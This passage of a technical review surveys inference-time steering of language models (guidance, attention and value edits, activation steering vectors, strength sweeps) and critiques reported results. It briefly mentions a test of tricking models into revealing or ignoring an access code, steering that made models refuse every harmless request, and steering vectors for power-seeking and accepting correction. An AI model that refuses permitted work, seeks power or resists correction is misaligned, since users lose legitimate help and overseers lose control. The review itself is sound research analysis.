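The chosen text makes B 20 times as likely, so each increase of 1 in the scale multiplies B's score by 20, while A's is multiplied by only 1.25. B overtakes A at a scale of about 2.4. At a scale of 3, B's score is about five times A's, even though the model gives B only a 1% chance given the whole prompt.

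A plausibility threshold prevents this. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep a token only if its probability with the full prompt is at least α times that of the most likely token, with α set to 0.1. If A is the most likely token in the example, the cutoff is 0.05. B falls below it and scores zero, however much the chosen text raises its probability. Guidance then reorders only tokens that are already fairly likely with the full prompt. Mu and colleagues found that the threshold gave modest gains.

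The operator also has to decide what the second run should contain. Sanchez and colleagues applied guidance to a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. For the second run they replaced the edited system prompt with the default one, a technique called negative prompting. If the only difference is that one prompt asks for a "sad" response and the other for an "appropriate" one, guidance exaggerates only that difference. Context Steering, which He and colleagues proposed in 2024 for personalising answers, keeps the question in both runs but omits a description of the user from the second. Its strength setting, λ, corresponds to a guidance scale of 1 + λ, so a negative λ makes the description count for less.

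### What guidance improves and what it harms

Sanchez and colleagues compared scales of 1 and 1.5 on standard tests. These are some of the results for LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023.

| Test | Task | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible ending | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 73.1% | 71.8% |
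| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous word refers to | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| TriviaQA | Recall a fact | 56.0% | 52.7% |

With guidance, WinoGrande scores fell for all 15 models compared, and BoolQ and TriviaQA scores fell for all four sizes of LLaMA. Guidance may plausibly help when the answer depends on the prompt and hurt when it depends on stored knowledge, but this can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ supplies the relevant passage. Sanchez and colleagues had no explanation for the WinoGrande result.

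Guidance also makes outputs less varied. On 164 programming tasks, a small code model solved 11.0% at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a scale of 1.1 and 8.6% at a scale of 2. With 100 attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 22.0% without guidance to 20.1% at a scale of 1.1 and 17.6% at a scale of 2. With guidance, the model never solved some difficult tasks that it had occasionally solved without it. Guidance is therefore risky for anyone who plans to sample many answers and keep the best. On school mathematics problems, high scales still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong.

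In the chatbot test, 71 people cast 611 votes comparing responses with and without guidance. At a scale of 3, they judged the guided response better at following the system prompt 75% of the time and more relevant to the user's question 52% of the time. Relevance declined at scales of 4 and above. The votes covered six scales, so there were probably only about 100 for each, and the true figure for following the system prompt at a scale of 3 could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-80s.

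The second run roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because a guided model performs about as well as an unguided one twice its size. They found no statistically significant difference on five of nine tests, but this doesn't establish that the two models perform equally well. Each model did better on two of the other four tests.

Mu and colleagues provide better evidence about system prompts. Their tests include 504 conversations containing examples of an unrelated task, meant to distract the model from its instructions (the "distractors" below). System-IFEval puts checkable requirements, such as using capital letters, in the system prompt. TensorTrust contains attempts to trick the model into revealing or ignoring an access code. The table shows pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after the researchers fine-tuned it to follow system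 prompts.

| Test | No guidance | Best guidance | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, best guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| System-IFEval | 66.6% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

The "best" columns report the highest score from ten guidance scales, chosen on the same test cases, so they overstate the benefit of guidance. Even so, the original model's gains on distractors and System-IFEval are too large to be chance, and most of the ten scales produced gains nearly as large. Fine-tuning alone did better than guidance on all three tests, and adding guidance to the fine-tuned model helped little. Guidance therefore seems most useful to someone who can run a model but can't train it.

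Guidance may also be unreliable across prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) tested it on 13 kinds of task with 200 prompts each. In every kind, some prompts succeeded only with guidance, some succeeded without it, some failed either way and some did worse because of it. The paper's weight of 2 corresponds to a guidance scale of 3 in the formula above.

This finding concerns masked diffusion language models, which fill in a blank sequence over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The same pattern may well hold for ordinary models, but the experiment doesn't show that. Zhou and colleagues also switched guidance off partway through, at a point they estimated for each prompt. On all 13 kinds of task, the success rate was at most three percentage points below that of full guidance. On one that required a given sentiment, it rose from 66.6% to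 70.8%, so late guidance was evidently doing harm there. Finding the right point took repeated runs of each prompt. A predictor that needed less computation worked on the kinds of task it was trained on but did no better than chance on new ones.

### Three ways to redirect attention

Attention steering acts on the attention weights instead of the final prediction. Because those weights sum to one, adding a constant to some of the scores behind them works like a logit bias. If an instruction receives a share ψ of a head's attention, and the operator multiplies its weights by M before the head normalises them, the share becomes

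Mψ / (1 − ψ + Mψ)

PASTA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies the attention weights of everything outside the instruction by a small number, typically 0.01. After normalisation, this is the same as multiplying the instruction's weights by 100. PASTA does this only in selected attention heads, which the operator finds by steering each head separately on a set of examples and measuring the effect. This search can take thousands of runs.

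*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which increases attention to the instruction in any head, in any layer, where the instruction's share of attention, ψ, is below a target. It adds log(target/ψ) to the instruction's attention scores, which multiplies its weights by target/ψ before normalisation. Normalisation then leaves the share slightly below the target.

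*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. This multiplies the instruction's attention weights by e^B, regardless of the share they already have.

The formulas give these new shares for three starting points.

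| Initial share | PASTA, factor 0.01 | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 5% | 84% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 68% |

Over-steering happens because each head's attention has a fixed total, so whatever the instruction gains, the user's question and the other text lose. Where the instruction already had 30% of a head's attention, PASTA leaves only 2% for everything else. SpotLight makes no change in that case, but a high target causes a different problem in heads that normally give the instruction little attention, which may be because they serve an unrelated function. With a target of 40%, SpotLight would multiply the instruction's weights by 400 in a head that gave it 0.1% of its attention. A multiplier of 5 would raise that share only to about 0.5%.

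Guardieiro and colleagues formalise the trade-off by treating the prompt as a set of competing rules. If m rules from the instruction and k from elsewhere apply at some step, the boost multiplies the influence needed to override the instruction by

(m e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one rule on each side and a multiplier of 5, this factor is 3. In the same model, the weight on the other rule falls from 1/2 to 1/6, also by a factor of 3. The multiplier therefore weakens a useful message as much as a hostile one. The model is highly simplified, but it explains why no choice of B can protect against hostile messages without also affecting useful ones.

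### Gains and costs of attention steering

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as a minimum number of words. With a target of 10%, SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction from 42% to 51%. Across seven models, the average gain was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 for PASTA. SpotLight also improved answers to questions that require facts from several passages, but the researchers highlighted the passages that held those facts, which a user can't do without knowing which passages matter.

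In refusal tests, PASTA made two of the seven models refuse every harmless request. SpotLight at its usual target mostly avoided this, although two models answered slightly fewer harmless requests than before. Higher targets made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Repeating the instructions in the prompt is a simpler remedy for some failures. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start and by about 5% when they appeared at every turn.

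Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each figure below is the share of responses that showed the requested behaviour or, for question answering, gave the right answer.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
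| Avoiding toxicity | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

All three methods were clearly better than the instruction alone at expressing an emotion, but none improved on it in question answering or toxicity. Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that InstABoost never makes results worse than the instruction alone, but its toxicity score was 2 points lower. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the data neither confirm nor refute the claim.

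Guardieiro and colleagues also asked a judge model to rate fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. In one example, the model had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" At a target of 20%, SpotLight scored 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance. At 40%, its relevance score was 0 because the response described sadness and ignored the question. InstABoost kept a relevance score of 2 even at a multiplier of 19, though its fluency fell from 2 to 1. The 40% target is above the 10% to 30% range they considered when tuning SpotLight and four times the setting Venkateswaran and Contractor used, so that result illustrates excessive steering rather than SpotLight's normal behavior.

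The developers of the competing methods ran these comparisons, and each team's own method did best overall in its own tests. Mu and colleagues, who had no attention method of their own, tested split-softmax, an earlier technique that gives more attention to the system prompt. It produced little improvement in any setting they tried, whereas guidance helped. Attention steering can work, but the size of the benefit on a new task is hard to predict.

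### Changing the keys or the values

Speed and memory use motivated much of the work in 2026. Modern software often computes attention with FlashAttention, which is fast partly because it never stores the full table of attention weights. PASTA and similar methods need that table because they edit it. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, PASTA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes.

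Their alternative, SEKA, edits each highlighted token's key vector before the model computes any attention. An attention score is the product of a query q and a key k, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. In simplified form, SEKA replaces the key with

k′ = k + gPk

where the matrix P picks out certain directions in the key and g sets the steering strength. The change adds g(q · Pk)/√d to the attention score. Unlike InstABoost's constant, this amount depends on the query, so a highlighted passage gains most from tokens whose queries match the amplified directions.

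To find those directions, Li and colleagues wrote prompts that paired the same passage with a relevant question, an irrelevant question or no question. They recorded the passage's keys in each case, then identified the directions associated with relevance using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix. SEKA acts only in heads where the keys change substantially between relevant and irrelevant questions. It added 0.03 seconds per prompt and used almost no extra memory.

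The clearest gains were on CounterFact, where a prompt gives an old fact, then a new one that contradicts it, and the model should use the new one. SEKA raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39% to 99%, compared with 93% for PASTA and 56% for putting asterisks around the new fact. The learned directions account for little of this gain, since random directions in the same heads reached 96%. They mattered more on a task of replacing "he" and "she" with "they", where Qwen3-4B scored 93.3% with SEKA but only 37% with random directions in all heads. The model scored 90.5% without steering and 93.9% with asterisks alone, slightly more than with SEKA.

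Emphasis helps only if it is selective. When the answer was in one of 30 passages, models tended to miss it if that passage was near the middle. Highlighting roughly the middle two thirds of the passages improved their answers in those cases. Highlighting all 30 made the tendency slightly worse, presumably because no passage then stood out.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues designed V-Steer for conflicts between a system prompt and a lower-priority message (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026). It changes the value vectors, which hold the content of each token, and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Doubling a token's value vector therefore doubles that token's contribution to a head's output.

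Attention steering reduces the contribution of the rest of the prompt, while scaling values leaves it unchanged. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to the system instruction, 60% to a conflicting request and 35% to other text. Multiplying the instruction's attention by 5 produces shares of 21%, 50% and 29%. Multiplying its values by 5 instead has the effect of weights of 25%, 60% and 35%. Because the conflicting request keeps its full contribution, V-Steer has to shrink it separately. The effective weights no longer sum to one, so a large factor can make the head's output larger than the model normally produces.

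V-Steer runs the model over the prompt and finds the most likely first token of the answer. For each head, it calculates how much the system instruction and the conflicting request each contributed directly to that token's logit. If the request contributed more, V-Steer enlarges the instruction's value vectors in that head and shrinks the request's. Software normally stores the prompt's value vectors for reuse, so a single edit lasts for the whole answer. Zeng and colleagues report that attention steering can make generation up to 2.4 times slower, whereas V-Steer barely changes its speed.

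In one test of conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the share of answers that obeyed the system prompt from 6.6% to 85.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9% to 92.0% for the 70B version. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" instead raised the share to only 10.8% and 31.7%. These scores measure only obedience to one constraint, so they don't show how good the rest of the answer was.

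The result can depend heavily on which words the operator marks. With longer instructions, a simpler rule for marking them cut the 8B model's score from 79.2% to 49.0%. V-Steer also cannot determine which instruction deserves priority. In another test, both instructions appeared in the user's message, one attributed to someone senior, such as a chief executive, and the other to someone junior, such as an intern. When Zeng and colleagues marked the junior person's instruction to be strengthened, the share of answers that obeyed the senior person fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

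## Adding a concept to the model's internal activations

A steering vector can add a concept that is not in the prompt, because the operator derives the vector from other texts in advance, whereas guidance and attention steering strengthen something the prompt already contains. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept such as formality corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. Moving the activations further in that direction should then make the text more formal.

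### Computing and adding the vector

The operator starts with pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour and in as little else as possible. Braun gives an example from a dataset about preferring immediate rewards. The model reads a question that offers $10 now or $100 after a week. One copy ends with the answer "B", which takes the $10, and the other ends with "A", which waits. The software records the activation at the answer token in a chosen layer for each copy. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the copies share, such as the topic and layout of the question. Averaging over many pairs then removes much of what is peculiar to any one question:

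s = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the answers that do and don't show the behaviour, and n is the number of pairs. The result equals the mean of a⁺ minus the mean of a⁻. During generation, the software replaces each activation a at that layer with a + λs, where λ is the steering strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, but two are enough to show the geometry. If the positive examples average (2, 1) and the negative ones average (0, 1), the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0). It moves an activation of (0.5, 3) to (2.5, 3) at strength 1 and to (8.5, 3) at strength 4. The second number doesn't change because both groups have the same average there. Strength 1 brings the first number close to the positive average of 2, but strength 4 pushes it far past that and makes the activation nearly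 three times its original length. Later layers then receive input unlike any they received in training, which is one likely reason high strengths damage fluency.

The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. If "B" were always the impatient answer, the vector would partly encode the letter B. Balancing the letters helps, but when Tan and colleagues tested the method in 2024, they found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens still explained some of the variation in results.

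A few hundred pairs are usually enough to compute a steering vector. Braun compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to a vector from 500. The smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh data.

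Strengths from different studies are often not comparable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, rescales its vector to length 1 before adding it. In the example, this would turn (2, 0) into (1, 0), so a strength of 4 would give (4.5, 3) instead of (8.5, 3). As a control, the same study also runs every test prompt through the steering software at strength 0, with greedy decoding, to detect any change the software itself causes.

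### Where the directions come from

PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, 2019), an early method, uses a second model to recognise the desired attribute. At each token, it calculates how to change the main model's activations to make that attribute more likely, rather than adding a ready-made direction. Repeating this calculation is slow. Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with one subtraction. It finds the difference between the activations for two texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds that difference during generation. But these texts differ in more than sentiment, and one pair can't average out the other differences. Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages over hundreds of pairs, as in the procedure for s. On two Llama 2 chat models, it shifted seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in both multiple-choice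 and open-ended answers, though by very different amounts.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

a ≈ b + Σ f(i) d(i)

Here d(i) is the direction of feature i, f(i) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. To steer with a feature, they raise f(i), which adds a multiple of d(i) to the activation. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which brought up the bridge in unrelated answers. Features can also help researchers design other steering vectors. SAE-TS, by Chalnev and colleagues (2024), predicts which features a candidate vector will activate, then builds a vector that activates the target feature and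 as few others as possible.

The labels are the weakest part of this method, because a feature may help to reconstruct activations without playing any distinct part in how the model produces its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and propose training the model with named concepts from the start. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to route part of its computation through one direction per concept just before the output, while an unlabelled channel carries whatever the concepts miss. The contributions add up exactly to the logits, so amplifying a concept should add a calculable amount to each token's logit, much like a learned logit bias. They report average benchmark scores within about 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times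 as much computation. Because the concepts are built in during training, the approach can't be used to steer an existing model.

### How often steering moves the model the right way

Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023 and which is small by current standards. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 of 32, and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured success by the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. If steering raises this difference from −3 to −1.5, the effect is positive even though the model still prefers the other answer. A negative effect means steering made the matching answer less likely.

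The average effect was positive, but the vector shifted the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type of prompt Braun used to build it. Across datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also shift the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so the method had almost no benefit on the worst datasets.

Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an explicit instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets. Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve it either. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), ordinary strengths had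 little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but it made many of the completions incoherent or off topic.

### Predicting which vectors will work

In Braun's study, two measurements of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is how closely the pairs' activation differences align with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to it. Differences of (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 to it, so the steering vector points in a very different direction from either one. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

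The other predictor is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index, the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread within each group. For example, if the means are 2 and 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the index is 4 and two bell curves would overlap by about 5%. If the standard deviation is 2, the index is 1 and the overlap is about 62%. Steering again tended to have larger and more consistent effects when the index was higher.

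Vector length may explain part of the relationship with effect size. The behaviours that were easier to steer also had longer difference vectors, so the same steering strength moved their activations further. Length alone is a less convincing explanation for why fewer questions moved the wrong way, since lengthening a vector doesn't correct its direction.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports similar correlations in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with the steering effect was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variation, and remained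 at 0.74 after they controlled for either dataset or layer. Agreement between pairs predicted the effect nearly as well. They averaged the effect over all questions in a dataset, so the result doesn't show how many individual questions moved the wrong way. All the questions were multiple choice.

To investigate why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from a known concept direction plus noise. Separation correlated strongly with how well the calculated vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that many vectors fail because the examples yield the wrong direction. Braun concludes that many behaviours have no single direction at all. The artificial data can't show which explanation is right, because Bhattarai and Alhanai built them around one correct direction. Scattered differences in real data could also mean that a dataset's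 questions don't all test the same behaviour.

### Layers where the direction has no effect

A direction can separate the examples almost perfectly and still not affect the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. With 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups, whether or not the model uses the difference between them.

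Billa proposes a different test based on the logit lens, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. The test uses a set of prompts with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and the score is the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit. A high score means the layer already holds the answer in a form the output stage can decode.

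Billa applied the test to up to 24 pairs of opposing concepts, such as Europe and Asia, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. A concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation arises because many concepts had scores and effects near zero. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The test was clearly wrong about odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B. The pair had a moderate score, but steering changed the target's probability by less than one percentage point. The vector promoted more than 13,000 other tokens more strongly than "odd".

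These results also complicate the usual advice to steer at a middle layer. When Billa tried to redirect answers about London to Paris in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer left the completions unchanged. At layer 22 of 26, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". For refusal in a small Llama model, however, steering worked from the middle layer onwards. It is therefore worth trying several layers before concluding that a new concept can't be steered. All the concepts in the main test had single-token answers, which may favour late layers because they are closest to the choice of the next token.

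Billa also classified the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the most likely token. A clustering algorithm grouped them by five measurements of their activations. The percentages are ranges across three families of concepts. Billa doesn't name the model for this analysis, but most of the paper's experiments use Gemma-2-2B.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations show |
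|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the concept |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Nothing unusual; the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Tiny random changes have large effects on the output |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Changes have little effect, and the concept is weak |

The classification suggests different remedies. A near miss may need only a slightly larger push, while Billa recommends trying an adjacent layer for a chaotic prompt. Billa attributes the "wrong direction" failures to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts. This is doubtful, because an activation on the opposite side of the concept also points away from it, and those are the prompts that most need steering. The groups overlap considerably, and a range of 30% to 90% is too wide to predict much about a new concept.

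### Choosing which token to record

Some apparent failures come from recording activations at the wrong token. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts in five classes on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements. Half of the prompts began with an instruction that evokes the concept, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header and a new line. The researchers built separate vectors from the activations at each of these four tokens. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully, rounded to the nearest whole number.

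| Class of concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | New line | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| Love of a place | 77% | 7% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| Personas | 46% | 25% | 63% | 33% | 63% |
| Experts | 36% | 14% | 55% | 34% | 79% |
| Moods | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 61% | 27% | 49% | 40% | 78% |

No single token works well for every concept. The opening marker works for about three quarters of the fears, but a researcher who used only the closing marker would conclude that the model can't be steered towards most of them. The last column shows a method that chooses, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction, on the theory that this token has absorbed most of the concept. With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test.

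Two further changes raised the success rate to about 95%. One uses the amount of attention to the instruction as a training label, so prompts on which the instruction had little effect count for less. The other steers only the layers where attention to the instruction is significantly higher than chance. The study's main results use a more elaborate learning algorithm than subtracting averages, but the choice of token also mattered with that simpler method. The researchers also report large improvements in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

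These results weaken the case that some behaviours have no usable direction. Braun's main analysis of agreement between pairs used activations from the answer token at layer 13, so some datasets with scattered differences might have given a coherent direction at another position. However, the two studies measure different things, and Davarmanesh and colleagues' count of the concepts they could steer doesn't show how often a successful vector fails on individual prompts.

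### Curved paths

Better extraction won't fully solve the problem if a concept doesn't lie along a straight line. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight path between opposite points on the circle passes through the empty centre, while the longer path around the edge stays near activations that the model actually produces.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) raise a related objection to steering vectors in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a steered activation is almost never one that a prompt could produce. This is a good reason not to treat success with steering as evidence about what prompts can do. It is a weaker argument for curved paths, because prompts consist of discrete tokens and can produce only a scattered set of activations. Almost any continuous change, even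 a tiny or curved one, will miss them.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight step with a curved one. The method describes each activation by combinations of its coordinates, such as squares and products, and keeps the main directions of variation. In that description, it moves the activation a fixed step in the direction from the negative average to the positive average, then converts the result back into an ordinary activation. A straight step in the new description is a curved step in the original space, and its direction and size depend on where the activation started. The method also restores whatever part of the original activation was lost because the description couldn't represent it.

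The researchers tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the first four concepts in the table, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the last four, they are increases in a judge model's score, out of 100, for open-ended answers.

| Concept | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
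|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. The paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong. The multiple-choice results for Phi also need caution because the straight-steering baseline may have used a layer or strength unsuited to multiple choice. Straight steering changed Phi's choices by less than 3 points but its trait scores by at least 61.

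The direct evidence of curvature is also less clear than it looks. Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress the activations, then divided the distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the compressed space. They interpret ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. But compression can shrink distances, which would raise the ratio even for a flat surface unless both distances are on the same scale. They found better evidence when they split the activations for one behaviour into clusters and each cluster had a different best steering direction.

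*IDEEA* (2026) moves activations in straight steps, but calculates a separate vector for each cluster of negative examples. For each input, it uses the vector that best matches the input's activation. In tests of truthfulness, single vectors often pushed the model into refusing to answer, and *IDEEA* avoided this. A judge of truthfulness accepts "I have no comment", so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Detecting the problem therefore required a separate measure of informativeness.

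*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also keeps the single vector, but uses "curvature" differently, to mean how abruptly the model's behaviour changes as the steering vector shifts in a given direction. The behaviour is extremely sensitive to shifts in some directions. The correction removes the vector's components along the most sensitive ones, which barely changes the vector's direction or length. Applying the corrected vector takes one addition per token, whereas curved steering has to convert every activation into the new description and back.

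## Setting the steering strength without losing fluency or accuracy

A steering vector with a good direction can still ruin the output if the operator adds too much of it. Operators usually find a workable strength by running a sweep, in which they test several values on the same prompts and record both the target effect and any loss of fluency or accuracy.

### Running a strength sweep

The operator sets some prompts aside for tuning, then generates responses at strength 0 and at several higher strengths, keeping the layer and decoding settings fixed. At each strength, the operator measures the target effect, perplexity, repetition and accuracy on a task with known answers. The table shows invented results for a vector meant to make answers more formal.

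| Strength | Formal answers | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14 | 2% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 14 | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 71% | 15 | 3% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 24 | 9% | 69% |
| 4 | 75% | 11 | 46% | 51% |

Strength 4 produces the worst text but has the best perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict. Going from 2 to 3 makes 7% more of the answers formal but 9% fewer of them correct. It is best to set limits on the loss of fluency and accuracy before looking at the results, then choose the lowest strength that has enough effect within those limits. Someone who needs 70% formal answers and can accept a 3-point loss of accuracy would choose strength 2. The chosen strength then needs testing on new prompts, because picking the best of several values exaggerates how good it is. Small accuracy losses are also hard to detect, since a score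 of 80% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, although comparing the answers question by question can reveal smaller drops.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) ran such a sweep on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, steering them away from toxic language or towards fear or sadness. As strength increased, the effect grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable up to a point, then rose sharply along with repetition. The researchers chose strengths just below that point, which leaves little margin for prompts that are more sensitive than average. They didn't measure task accuracy. A high target score doesn't guarantee fluency either. A classifier gave a 98% probability of fear to a steered sample containing "But I don still coming back into the forest every day".

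A dose study by Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows why accuracy needs its own test. Models often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They tend to reject "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", although it is logically valid. To correct this, the researchers trained small networks to predict the activation that the model would have if letters replaced the content words, as in "All X need Y". Steering blends this prediction â with the actual activation a:

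a′ = (1 − α)a + αâ

The strength α rises from zero at the start of the argument to a maximum at its last token. Maraia and colleagues tested maximum strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 on six models, and about 0.4 to 0.6 worked best. In English, the average score, which multiplies accuracy by one minus the bias towards believable conclusions, rose from 58 to 97. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at maximum strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% only at 0.8 and above.

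On a general knowledge and reasoning test, accuracy fell more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in formal logic and abstract algebra. This is expected from an intervention that suppresses word meanings. Perplexity alone would not have shown which subjects lost more accuracy.

The two studies also used perplexity differently. Eshraghi and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to score the text that the steered model wrote. Maraia and colleagues measured how well the steered model predicted existing web pages. Repetitive output can't improve the second measure, because the text is fixed, but it is a weaker indication of what the model would write by itself.

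### What one unit of strength means

A blending strength of 0.5 is halfway to replacing the activation. It has no such meaning for an ordinary steering vector, where the software adds λs to the activation a. The size of that push relative to the activation is

λ‖s‖ / ‖a‖

where the double bars denote length. A push of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only a tenth as long as one of length 100. Since activation lengths differ between layers and models, the same coefficient can be far too strong in one place and negligible in another.

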